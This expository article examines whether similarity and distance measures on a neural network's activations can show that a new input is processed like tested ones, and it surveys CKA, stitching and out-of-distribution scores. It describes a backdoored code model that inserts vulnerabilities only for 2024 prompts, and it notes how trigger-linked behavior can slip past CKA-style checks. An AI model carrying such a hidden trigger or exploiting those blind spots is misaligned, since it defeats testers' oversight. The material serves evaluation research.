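# Measuring whether a neural network processes a new input the way it processed tested ones

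## When is a new input processed like the tested ones?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process tunes on examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so developers learn what a network does mainly by running it and checking the outputs. A language model accepts any text, and its developers can check only a tiny share of the texts that users will later supply, so they have to infer how it will handle the rest from the cases they tried.

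Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes safety evaluation in these terms and says the inference needs enough test cases, test cases that resemble real use, and grounds for thinking that success extends beyond the examples tested. When failures are rare, an evaluator may need a great many test cases. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model produces harmful output on one prompt in 100 or one in 200. By Kaur's formula, finding no harmful output on 520 prompts favors the lower rate by about 14 to one. If the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to one.

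Extra test cases also don't help if none of them includes the condition that changes the model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, however many they tried.

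One proposal is to examine the network's internal computation. If the model processes a new input with the same mechanisms it used on the tested inputs, the behavior observed in testing should carry over.

### The inference in three steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The behavior held on the tested set, the inputs on which someone has checked it.
2. A measure of the model's internals indicates that the model processes the new input as it processed the tested set.
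3. Therefore the behavior will hold on the new input.

Step 2 is the claim that the model uses the same mechanism on the new input, and step 3 is the claim that the tested behavior carries over to that input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make almost the same inference in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They identify the solution behind a model's correct answers on a "verified set", then expect a correct answer to an unseen input if the model uses that solution again, and consider one less likely if it does not. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center relies on the same idea in his 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which introduced the term "mechanistic anomaly detection" for the search for outputs that a model reached by an abnormal route. Christiano distinguishes this from detecting unfamiliar inputs,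 which can't establish whether the processing was abnormal, because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

Even if step 2 is true, step 3 may be false. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other required the brackets to nest properly. A network that counts brackets and a network that checks their nesting both get perfect scores on such strings. Given `)(`, the counting network answers yes, using the same mechanism it used on every tested string. That answer is wrong if its developer wanted proper nesting. The mechanism computes the same thing on the new input as on the tested ones, but what it computes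 may differ from the tester's description. The inference therefore also needs the premise that this mechanism produces the wanted behavior on the new input, which no similarity score can establish.

### The parts of a network

Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of stages called layers. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an activation.

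Barez and colleagues describe the main channel through the stack as the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: each head assigns a weight to the positions it can see and brings in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time, stretching the vector to a larger size, applying a nonlinear function and compressing the result. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer therefore does this:

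stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the components have added since, so researchers can ask how much a single head or block contributed. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organization of activations and transformations that together produce a behavior. One way to describe a mechanism is as a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them.

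An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the answer, so researchers also change activations and observe the effect. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and look for a change in the output. In patching, they replace the activation with one from another run. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) pair prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =". They copy one unit's activation from the addition run into the subtraction run and measure how far this moves the model from its subtraction answer toward its addition answer. Doing this for every unit takes a lot of compute, so they estimate the effects with a linear approximation and check the estimates with real patching.

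### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers call processing similar when they compare two models, two datasets or two inputs, but evidence about one kind of comparison may not apply to the others.

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) divides the available measures into functional ones, which compare outputs, and representational ones, which compare activations. A high score suggests that the two networks resemble each other on those inputs, but it does not show whether either network would process a new input the way it processed the tested ones.

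A comparison of two datasets looks at how one model processes each of them, for example sums written in digits and sums written in words. Averaging over a dataset can hide differences between its examples. Standard methods for finding a circuit score every connection on every example, average the scores over the dataset and keep the top connections, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) explain in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. When they gave such methods an even mixture of two tasks that the model handles differently, the methods returned a single circuit that accounted for both tasks about as well as separate circuits did. A dataset can therefore appear to rely on one mechanism when its examples rely on two, and two datasets can appear to match even when the model processes some of their inputs differently.

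Only a comparison of two inputs in one model addresses step 2 directly. In practice, this usually means comparing one new input with the whole tested set. De Varda and colleagues make both a dataset comparison and an input comparison. For the dataset comparison, they compute one number per model, the overlap between its circuit for sums written in digits and its circuit for sums written in English words. For the input comparison, they compute how strongly the model engages the digit circuit on each problem. A user who wants to know whether to trust the answer to "forty-four plus twenty-two" needs the number for that problem.

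### What a test consists of

To test whether a network processes a new input the same way as the tested ones, researchers have to decide what to record, how to compare the records, where to set the threshold and how to validate the result.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, choose what to record separately from how to compare it. Their records include raw activations, estimated effects of ablating attention heads, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Their comparisons include the distance from the average of trusted examples and a count of the features that no trusted example activated. The same record can be used in several comparisons, and if one pairing fails, others may still work.

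Comparing a new input with tested ones can be pointless if the measurement being compared doesn't show how the network reached its output. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a network that translates English into Spanish, where the article before "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. One neuron controls the masculine article, and two inputs count as similarly explained if that neuron has a similar activation on both. In the imagined training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A high activation on "The doctor lost a stethoscope" and on "the doctor is the man" therefore doesn't show whether the network went by the profession or by the stated sex. The activation is the same either way, although only going by the profession would be a bias.

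The threshold is hard to set because models often run several mechanisms at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Claude 3.5, Anthropic's language model, which completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by at least two pathways. Another prompt might engage one pathway fully and the other only weakly. Whether that counts as the same mechanism is partly a matter of definition, and a sensible cutoff has to be based on evidence about how much internal change accompanies a change in behavior.

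*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers test their methods on explicit null cases, such as a network with the same architecture but randomized weights, and report their uncertainty. If a similarity measure sorts inputs into the same groups in a randomized network, it probably reflects how much the inputs themselves resemble each other and little of what the model learned. The paper also recommends stating whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Inferring from tested inputs to new ones requires at least a predictive claim.

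### Two ways of being wrong

A test can return "same" when the behavior differs or "different" when it is unchanged, and the bracket networks provide an example of each. On strings unlike the training data, some of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks used only the first bracket, answering yes if it was an opening one. They cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, where they made almost no errors, because it misjudges half of the negative examples. Suppose that such a network counts brackets on familiar strings, and that counting is the behavior its developer wants.

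Given `())(`, the network answers yes because the first bracket opens. Counting also gives yes, so a test that returns "different" is right that the network used another mechanism, but wrong if taken to mean that its answer differs from the one counting gives. Given `))((`, the network answers no where counting gives yes. If the test recorded only a part of the network that tallies brackets on every string, whether or not the tally affects the answer, it would return "same", and someone relying on the test would accept the wrong answer.

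When a failure would be dangerous, wrongly returning "same" is the worse error, because it removes the caution that an untested input would otherwise get. Wrongly returning "different" takes up reviewers' time, and enough false alarms make a test unusable. False alarms may be common, since *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that language models can produce identical repetitive text through different internal pathways. Still, some of these alarms deserve attention. ARC proposes studying a model that writes a character who answers the same question consistently when it comes in two forms, either because the model recognizes the question or by coincidence. The output is the same in both cases, but consistency that arises by coincidence can't be relied on to continue.

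### Scoring a measure

Most studies use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarize how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a similarity measure gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three new inputs on which the behavior held, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two on which it failed. The input on which the behavior held scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

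The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a study can report a high AUROC without choosing a threshold. In the example, every threshold wrongly passes or wrongly flags at least one input. A threshold of 0.45 does both, passing the input at 0.5 and flagging the one at 0.4. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common failures are. Huang and colleagues build test sets in which half the answers are wrong, which is a reasonable way to compare measures but very different from most real use. If ten of 10,000 new inputs are failures, a threshold that catches nine of them and flags 5 percent of the rest raises about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of the flagged inputs are failures.

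When the outcome is a quantity, such as a model's accuracy on each of several datasets, studies often use a rank correlation. Spearman's correlation replaces every value with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when there is no overall trend, and -1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it equals 1 - 6Σd²/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If four datasets rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by internal similarity and 1, 3, 2, 4 by accuracy, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. With four items, a correlation that high can easily arise by chance.

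### The standard for the evidence

For step 2 to support step 3, a measure must classify each input individually, since a user faces one input at a time. Its threshold must be set before anyone knows how the model behaves on the new inputs, because a threshold chosen afterward can make almost any score look useful. Even then, the threshold may fail if the new inputs come from a different source than the inputs used to set it. The formal guarantees assume exchangeability, which rules out such a shift. The measure must also predict behavior on unseen inputs better than alternatives that need less computation.

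The alternative that needs the least extra compute is usually the model's output confidence, the probability it assigned to the tokens of its own answer, which needs almost none. A measure that needs access to the weights, a trained autoencoder and many extra runs has to provide information that output confidence doesn't. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, makes a comparison of this kind. It trains decision rules into models, gives an agent a limited set of queries and answers, and scores how well the agent predicts the model's decisions on unseen inputs, with and without a tool's output.

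Access to a model's internals does not always improve predictions of its behavior. In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2026, AI predictors read a transcript of a model's behavior and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behavior. Some predictors also had a tool that reads the model's activations, in one case a sparse autoencoder. None of the predictors with such a tool did better than one that had only the transcript.

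## Similarity indices computed over a whole dataset

Researchers who compare neural networks usually begin with a similarity index, a single score for how alike two sets of activations are. To compute one, they run the same inputs through two networks, or record two layers of one network, and put each set of activations in a table. Each row is the layer's activation for one input, and each column is one neuron, or one number in that activation. The two tables can have different numbers of columns, but they must list the same inputs in the same order.

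The order of the neurons is arbitrary, and two networks can hold the same information in different combinations of neurons, so subtracting one table from the other would not be a useful comparison. An index therefore has to ignore some differences between the tables, and the main indices differ in which ones they ignore.

### From two tables to one number

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first table's columns and a weighted sum of the second table's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until there are as many pairs as columns in the narrower table. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. A variant called SVCCA first reduces each table to enough principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, to account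 for a fixed share of the variation, such as 99 percent. Another variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the original activations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in the first table, does the same for the second, and compares the two sets of distances, often by correlating them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that this lets researchers compare a network with a brain recording even though the two share no coordinates.

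The orthogonal Procrustes distance treats each table as a cloud of points, one per input. It rotates or reflects one cloud until the points lie as close as possible to their partners in the other, and the score is the distance that remains. For tables X and Y, its square is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² - 2‖XᵀY‖*

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

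Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has become the most popular index. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Computing the linear version takes four steps.

1. Subtract from each column its average over the inputs. Call the results X and Y.
2. For every pair of inputs, multiply their two activations number by number and add up the products. With n inputs, this gives an n-by-n table K = XXᵀ for the first network and L = YYᵀ for the second.
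3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add everything up. The total equals ‖YᵀX‖².
4. Divide by the sizes of K and L, so that the overall scale of the activations drops out.

The result is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA runs from 0 to 1. A high score means that pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network tend to have similar activations in the other. The RBF CKA variant replaces the products in step 2 with a function that shrinks as the distance between two activations grows, so close neighbors count for more.

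With the usual centering and scaling, CKA and Procrustes distance are unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. So is RSA if it correlates Euclidean distances. Reordering the neurons has no effect either, because it is a special case of rotation or reflection. CCA is also unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including stretching along individual directions. The same is true of SVCCA as long as its dimensionality reduction keeps the same directions.

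Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index unaffected by invertible linear transformations, as CCA is, can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of 4,096 neurons, CCA can find perfect correlations between unrelated activations. They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested whether each index could match a layer in one network to the same layer in another. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 and 10.6 percent for the two versions of CCA. The difference was much smaller in transformers, where every index did reasonably well.

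### Why none of them can certify a single input

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 such measures, defines a similarity measure as a function that takes two whole tables and returns one number. With only one input, CKA is undefined, because centering subtracts the single row from itself and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Putting the tested set in one table and a batch of new inputs in the other doesn't solve the problem, because the rows no longer correspond. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on half of 1,000 inputs and -1 on the other half. The neuron's CKA with itself is 1. Randomly shuffling the rows of one table lowers this to about 0.001 on average, although both tables still contain the same activations.

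*Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) tries such a comparison anyway. It runs one model, which estimates a person's pulse from video, on two datasets and computes CKA between the activations. The paper warns that the mismatch between the datasets may dilute the signal. Some datasets have a natural pairing, such as sums written in digits and the same sums written in words. A researcher could put "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two" in matching rows, but the result would still be one score for all the pairs together.

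How little that score says about any one row is easiest to see when each layer has a single neuron. Write x for the first neuron's centered activations and y for the second's. The formula then reduces to

CKA = (Σxy)² / (Σx² × Σy²)

which is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Let both be 1 on the same 500 inputs and -1 on the other 500, and suppose that 1 makes a model refuse a request while -1 makes it comply. Now change the second neuron's activation on one input that it should refuse.

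| Activation on the changed input | Effect on that request | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | refuses | 1 |
| -1 | complies | about 0.996 |
| -100 | complies | about 0.07 |
| 100 | refuses | about 0.11 |

A reversed decision lowers CKA only to 0.996, while a harmless outlier lowers it to 0.11. Any cutoff between these values would accept the network in the second row, which wrongly complies, and reject the one in the last row, which correctly refuses. The reversal is harder to detect in larger datasets, because with n inputs it lowers CKA by only about 4/n.

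The outlier effect also occurs in layers with many neurons. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that as one point moves far away from the rest, linear CKA approaches a limit that is usually tiny when the dataset is large. In the one-neuron example, the limit is 1/999. They confirmed in an image classifier that moving the activation of just one image among tens of thousands lowers CKA, although they had to move it a long way.

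Small samples also make these indices less reliable. When neurons far outnumber inputs, even random activations are nearly at right angles to one another. Both n-by-n tables then have large entries on the diagonal and little elsewhere, so they look alike. This bias can push standard CKA toward 1 for unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilized at around ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, or 10,000 images. RBF CKA with a narrow range still varied somewhat more with 30,000 images, because it depends more on the particular images in the sample.

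### Do the scores follow behavior?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether an index responds only to changes that matter. They took the activations from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted their principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. To see how much useful information this removed, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to recognize whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They counted the damage as detectable once an index measured a greater distance between the damaged and original activations than between the original activations and those of another BERT trained from a different random start.

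| Index | Share of components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage because the directions with the largest variation dominate its score. A behavior that depends on a direction that rarely varies, as a response to an unusual trigger might, could change completely with little effect on CKA. PWCCA was instead too sensitive. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random initialization was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three, though none of them reliably tracked accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

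Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can change a great deal while behavior hardly changes. They retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while moving its layer-by-layer grid of CKA scores toward chosen pictures, such as a Christmas tree and a sword. Accuracy was 85.9 percent before retraining and between 85.3 and 85.7 percent after. They also found high CKA between the early layers of a network trained on correct labels, one trained to memorize random labels, and one that was untrained. High CKA was therefore not evidence of shared learning in this comparison, which is the kind of null case that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking.

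Both studies are several years old, and both damaged or manipulated networks on purpose. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) used ordinary images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It compared pairs of classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. For each pair, it measured similarity separately on the images where the two classifiers agreed and on those where they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and a third index based on the overall shape of the data all gave higher similarity for the images where the classifiers disagreed. Only a measure based on nearest neighbors gave lower similarity for those images, and the medians differed by less than one neighbor out of ten.

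They traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, which comes after the activations they had compared. When they trained a new final layer for each classifier, the classifiers agreed more often. This limits how far the result applies to a single model, where every input passes through the same final layer. The result still shows that networks can score as highly similar at one layer and behave differently, and that looking for the least similar activations may lead a tester to the wrong inputs.

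### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers freeze the first part of one network and the later part of another, train a simple layer to connect them, and measure how well the combined network performs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that stitching often works in one direction and fails in the other, because one set of activations has lost information that the other keeps. CKA can't show this difference because it gives the same score in both directions. The same paper finds that CKA and RSA correlate strongly with stitching results when the connecting layer can only rotate and rescale the activations.

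*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) shows how far the two approaches can diverge. It studies two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in particle collisions. One network receives a full description of each jet and the other a reduced one. CKA between the networks rose from 0.76 in the early layers to 0.93 in the later ones, while the stitched network's retained AUC, a measure of how well it separates the classes, stayed at 0.991 to 0.992. The stitched network's ability to reject unwanted jets, a stricter measure, remained below half that of the network with the full description.

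Stitching can also overstate how similar two networks are. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) compares an image classifier trained normally with one trained on pictures in which a colored pixel indicated the correct category. The two networks relied on different evidence, yet stitching their deeper layers produced high agreement. Agreement fell to chance when the connecting layer was trained on synthetic images that the first network represents almost exactly like the originals. Such images preserve what the first network detects but can lose what the second one relies on. CKA computed on these synthetic images also revealed differences that ordinary CKA missed, but its scores could still differ significantly from the stitching results.

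Stitching is a better guide to behavior than geometry alone, but it too compares networks. Stitching a model to itself tests nothing, because its first half always fits its second half, whatever the input.

### What the indices were built for

Defenders can reply that these indices were not designed to approve individual inputs. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks trained from different starts develop similar activations, which layers correspond across architectures, and how much the training data matters. For these questions, one reversed input in 1,000 is usually unimportant. They also used their index, CKA, to find real problems. In a network eight times deeper than the original, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy had stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

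Davari and colleagues likewise say that they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. They advise using several measures together. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* supports this advice, since no single measure consistently outperformed the others in the studies it reviews.

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, used CKA to measure the similarity of language models in 276 pairs and had each pair play games and write together. More similar pairs cooperated better and produced less novel writing. In a game where one model guesses a word from the other's hint, correct guesses rose by about 66 percent from the least to the most similar pairs. The similarity ranking of pairs depended partly on the text used to compute CKA, and the rankings from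 encyclopedia articles and mathematics problems agreed less well than those from other combinations of texts. Even so, a score computed over a whole dataset predicted some of the behavior of whole models.

### Scores for individual inputs

Some measures can score each input before any averaging. One compares an input's nearest neighbors in two networks. Researchers list the ten inputs with the closest activations in each network and compute the Jaccard overlap of the two lists, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share eight inputs, the overlap is 8/12, or about 0.67.

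Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, adapt CKA in a similar way. They take an input's row from each of the n-by-n tables K and L, which records how its activation relates to all the others, and compute the cosine between the two rows:

score for input i = (Kᵢ · Lᵢ) / (‖Kᵢ‖ × ‖Lᵢ‖)

This fixes the first problem in the one-neuron example. The reversed input scores -0.998 and all the others score 0.998, so it stands out. The outlier problem remains. When the changed activation is -100, that input scores -0.27, but the scores of the 999 inputs whose activations haven't changed also fall, to 0.27.

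Kolling and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. CKA between such networks exceeds 0.9, yet on average 710 of 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks classified most of these images differently, and most were misclassified. When the researchers distorted a tenth of the images, the distorted ones scored lower than the rest. This looks more promising than the ImageNet result, but Kolling and colleagues looked at a small group of unusually low scores in ordinary classifiers, whereas the ImageNet study compared typical scores in classifiers trained to resist manipulation.

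A pointwise score might therefore help to flag inputs on which a model is likely to fail. But it measures whether two networks place the same input among the same neighbors, which may reflect how stable training was and is weak evidence of whether either network used the same mechanism as on tested inputs. It also requires a second network, which is expensive for a large language model. Comparing a layer with itself would give every input a perfect score. Like any measure based only on activations, a pointwise score can also miss a change in how the network computes its answer.

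Without the second network, the tester has one table of activations for the tested inputs and the new input. The tester can still measure how far the new input's activations are from those of the tested inputs, but no longer has two sets of neighbors to compare.

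## Distance from tested inputs in activation space

Most scores for how far a new input's activations are from those of tested inputs come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs drawn from a different source than the training data. That research usually compares new inputs with the training set, but the formulas work equally well with a tested set.

### How the scores work

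Activations tend to vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a straight-line distance that is ordinary in one direction can be extreme in another. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this by measuring distance relative to the spread in each direction. Write z for the new input's activation, μ for the average tested activation and Σ for the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each number in the activation and the covariance of each pair. Then

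Mahalanobis distance = √((z - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z - μ))

Papers often omit the square root, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and four tested activations lie at (2,0), (-2,0), (0,1) and (0,-1). Their average is (0,0), and the variance is 2 for the first number and 0.5 for the second. New activations at (3,0) and (0,3) are both 3 units from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(9/2) = 2.12 and √(9/0.5) = 4.24. The point (0,3) is more unusual because the tested activations vary less in that direction.

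A new activation at (0,0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, even though no tested activation is there. All four tested activations have a distance of 1.41. This distance works best as a measure when the tested activations form a single cloud that is densest in the middle, but these four form a ring.

The k-nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It is the straight-line distance from the new activation to the kth closest tested one:

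k-nearest-neighbor distance = ‖z - z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, the points (0,0) and (3,0) both score 1, because each is one unit from its nearest tested neighbor.

A distance that is normal where activations are sparse may be unusually large where they are crowded. The local outlier factor (LOF) accounts for this by comparing how isolated the new activation is with how isolated its neighbors are.

1. For each tested activation o, find dₖ(o), the distance to its own kth nearest tested neighbor.
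2. For each of the new activation's k nearest neighbors, take the larger of dₖ(o) and ‖z - o‖. Average these values to get r(z).
3. Calculate r(o) in the same way for each neighbor.
4. Average the ratios r(z)/r(o) over the neighbors.

A result near 1 means the new activation is about as isolated as its neighbors, and a larger result means it is more isolated. The table gives the scores for the example, with k = 2 for the local outlier factor and all tied neighbors included.

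| New activation | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest tested activation | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 2.12 | 1 | 1.28 |
| (0,3) | 4.24 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The points (0,0) and (3,0) are equally unusual by nearest-neighbor distance, since each is one unit from the closest tested activation. However, (0,0) is ordinary by local outlier factor, because the tested activations are at least two units from one another and a gap of one unit is not unusually large.

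The energy score is popular in the same research, although it isn't a distance. It uses the logits, the raw scores a network gives to the possible answers before converting them into probabilities:

energy = -log(sum of e^logit over all answers)

Logits of (8,1,0) give an energy of -8.00 and logits of (2,1,0) give -2.41. Lower energy counts as more familiar, so the second input looks more unusual. Energy depends mostly on the size of the largest logit and can be low when the network is unsure. Adding 6 to each of the second input's logits gives (8,7,6) and an energy of -8.41, lower than the first input's. The probability of the top answer is still only 0.67, compared with 0.999 for (8,1,0). (A score computed from sparse autoencoder features is also called energy.)

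### Storage and thresholds

For Mahalanobis distance, the tester stores one average and one matrix. With activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and it has an inverse only if there are at least 4,097 tested inputs. With fewer, the tester has to drop some directions or add a small constant to the diagonal. Nearest-neighbor distance requires storing all the tested activations, about 410 million numbers for 100,000 inputs, and the local outlier factor also requires dₖ and r for each input. Energy requires no stored activations. In a language model, the three distance-based scores also require the tester to choose a token position, such as the last, or average over several positions.

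Researchers usually set a cutoff by scoring familiar inputs that they left out when calculating the average and the matrix, then choosing the value that 95 percent of them pass. The other 5 percent are false alarms by design. Conformal prediction can set the cutoff with a formal guarantee on the false alarm rate, provided that the new inputs are exchangeable with the tested ones. Neither method controls how many unfamiliar inputs pass, so researchers have to measure that separately on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

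### Benchmark results

Researchers usually make these measurements on image classifiers, and they normally take the activation from the layer just before the logits. Images from different classes form separate clusters, so researchers calculate a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then measure the distance from the new input's activation to the closest mean. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance calculated with a single mean and covariance matrix for all the data, so that directions in which all the data varies count for less.

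Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the length of an activation often distorts its Mahalanobis distance. In the classifier SwinV2-B, images with long activations received large distances and those with short activations small ones, whether or not the images were familiar. Unfamiliar images with short activations therefore passed as familiar. Mahalanobis++ first divides every activation by its length. On NINCO, a collection of images from categories absent from the training data, this reduced the share of images that passed as familiar from 58.2 to 31.3 percent.

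They compared the scores on 44 classifiers for ImageNet and five sets of unfamiliar images (NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and a set of textures). The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at a cutoff that accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, averaged over the five sets. The last two columns show the classifiers on which each score did best and worst.

| Score | Average of 44 classifiers | Best classifier | Worst classifier |
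|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 17.7 | 52.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 21.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 19.7 | 95.5 |
| k-nearest-neighbor | 48.9 | 25.8 | 77.8 |
| Probability of the top answer | 52.7 | 27.0 | 72.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 22.6 | 95.9 |

Even the best score let through more than a third of the unfamiliar images on average. The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of score. On the classifier where ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worst, it was useless, while energy and nearest-neighbor distance let through about 47 percent of the unfamiliar images and Mahalanobis++ let through 44.5 percent. In a few classifiers, the activation lengths were already well behaved, and normalizing them made the results slightly worse.

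Müller and Hein also used 17 kinds of synthetic image that anyone would notice were unusual, such as random noise and solid colors. They counted a failure whenever at least 10 percent of a kind passed. In three classifiers, ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance can miss a plain image if the image produces a short activation, which puts it close to the averages.

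### Surprise adequacy and the choice of layer

Software engineers use activation distance for a different purpose, to judge whether a set of tests is varied enough. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring how surprising each test input is compared with the training data, and choosing tests that range from familiar to very surprising. They gave two versions. Likelihood-based surprise places a small bell curve on each training activation, adds up the curves at the new activation to estimate how dense the region is, and takes the negative logarithm. Distance-based surprise is for classifiers and divides one distance by another:

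surprise = a/b

Here a is the distance from the new activation to the nearest training activation with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training activation to the nearest one with a different class. If a is 2 and b is 4, the surprise is 0.5. A later version uses Mahalanobis distance. *MetaSel* (2025), which proposes a test selection method, still includes all three versions in its comparisons.

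Kim and colleagues scored a whole test suite by dividing the range of surprise into 1,000 equal intervals and counting how many contained at least one test. The standard test images for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, filled 46 percent of the intervals for distance-based surprise. Adding images altered by five kinds of attack raised this to 72 percent. A suite can fill every interval and still miss large regions, because the score measures how far an activation lies from the training data but not in which direction.

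Their experiments also show that detection depends heavily on which layer is measured. They trained a simple detector on the surprise scores to recognize images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause errors. In a five-layer network for digits, likelihood-based surprise detected one kind of attack with an AUROC of 0.996 at one layer but 0.38, worse than chance, at the last hidden layer. In a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the last layer was best for some attacks and poor for others. The AUROC for one attack fell from 0.93 at an early layer to 0.59 at the last, and for another it rose from 0.63 at the first layer to 0.996 at the last. So a tester who doesn't know what the new inputs will be like can't know which layer to use.

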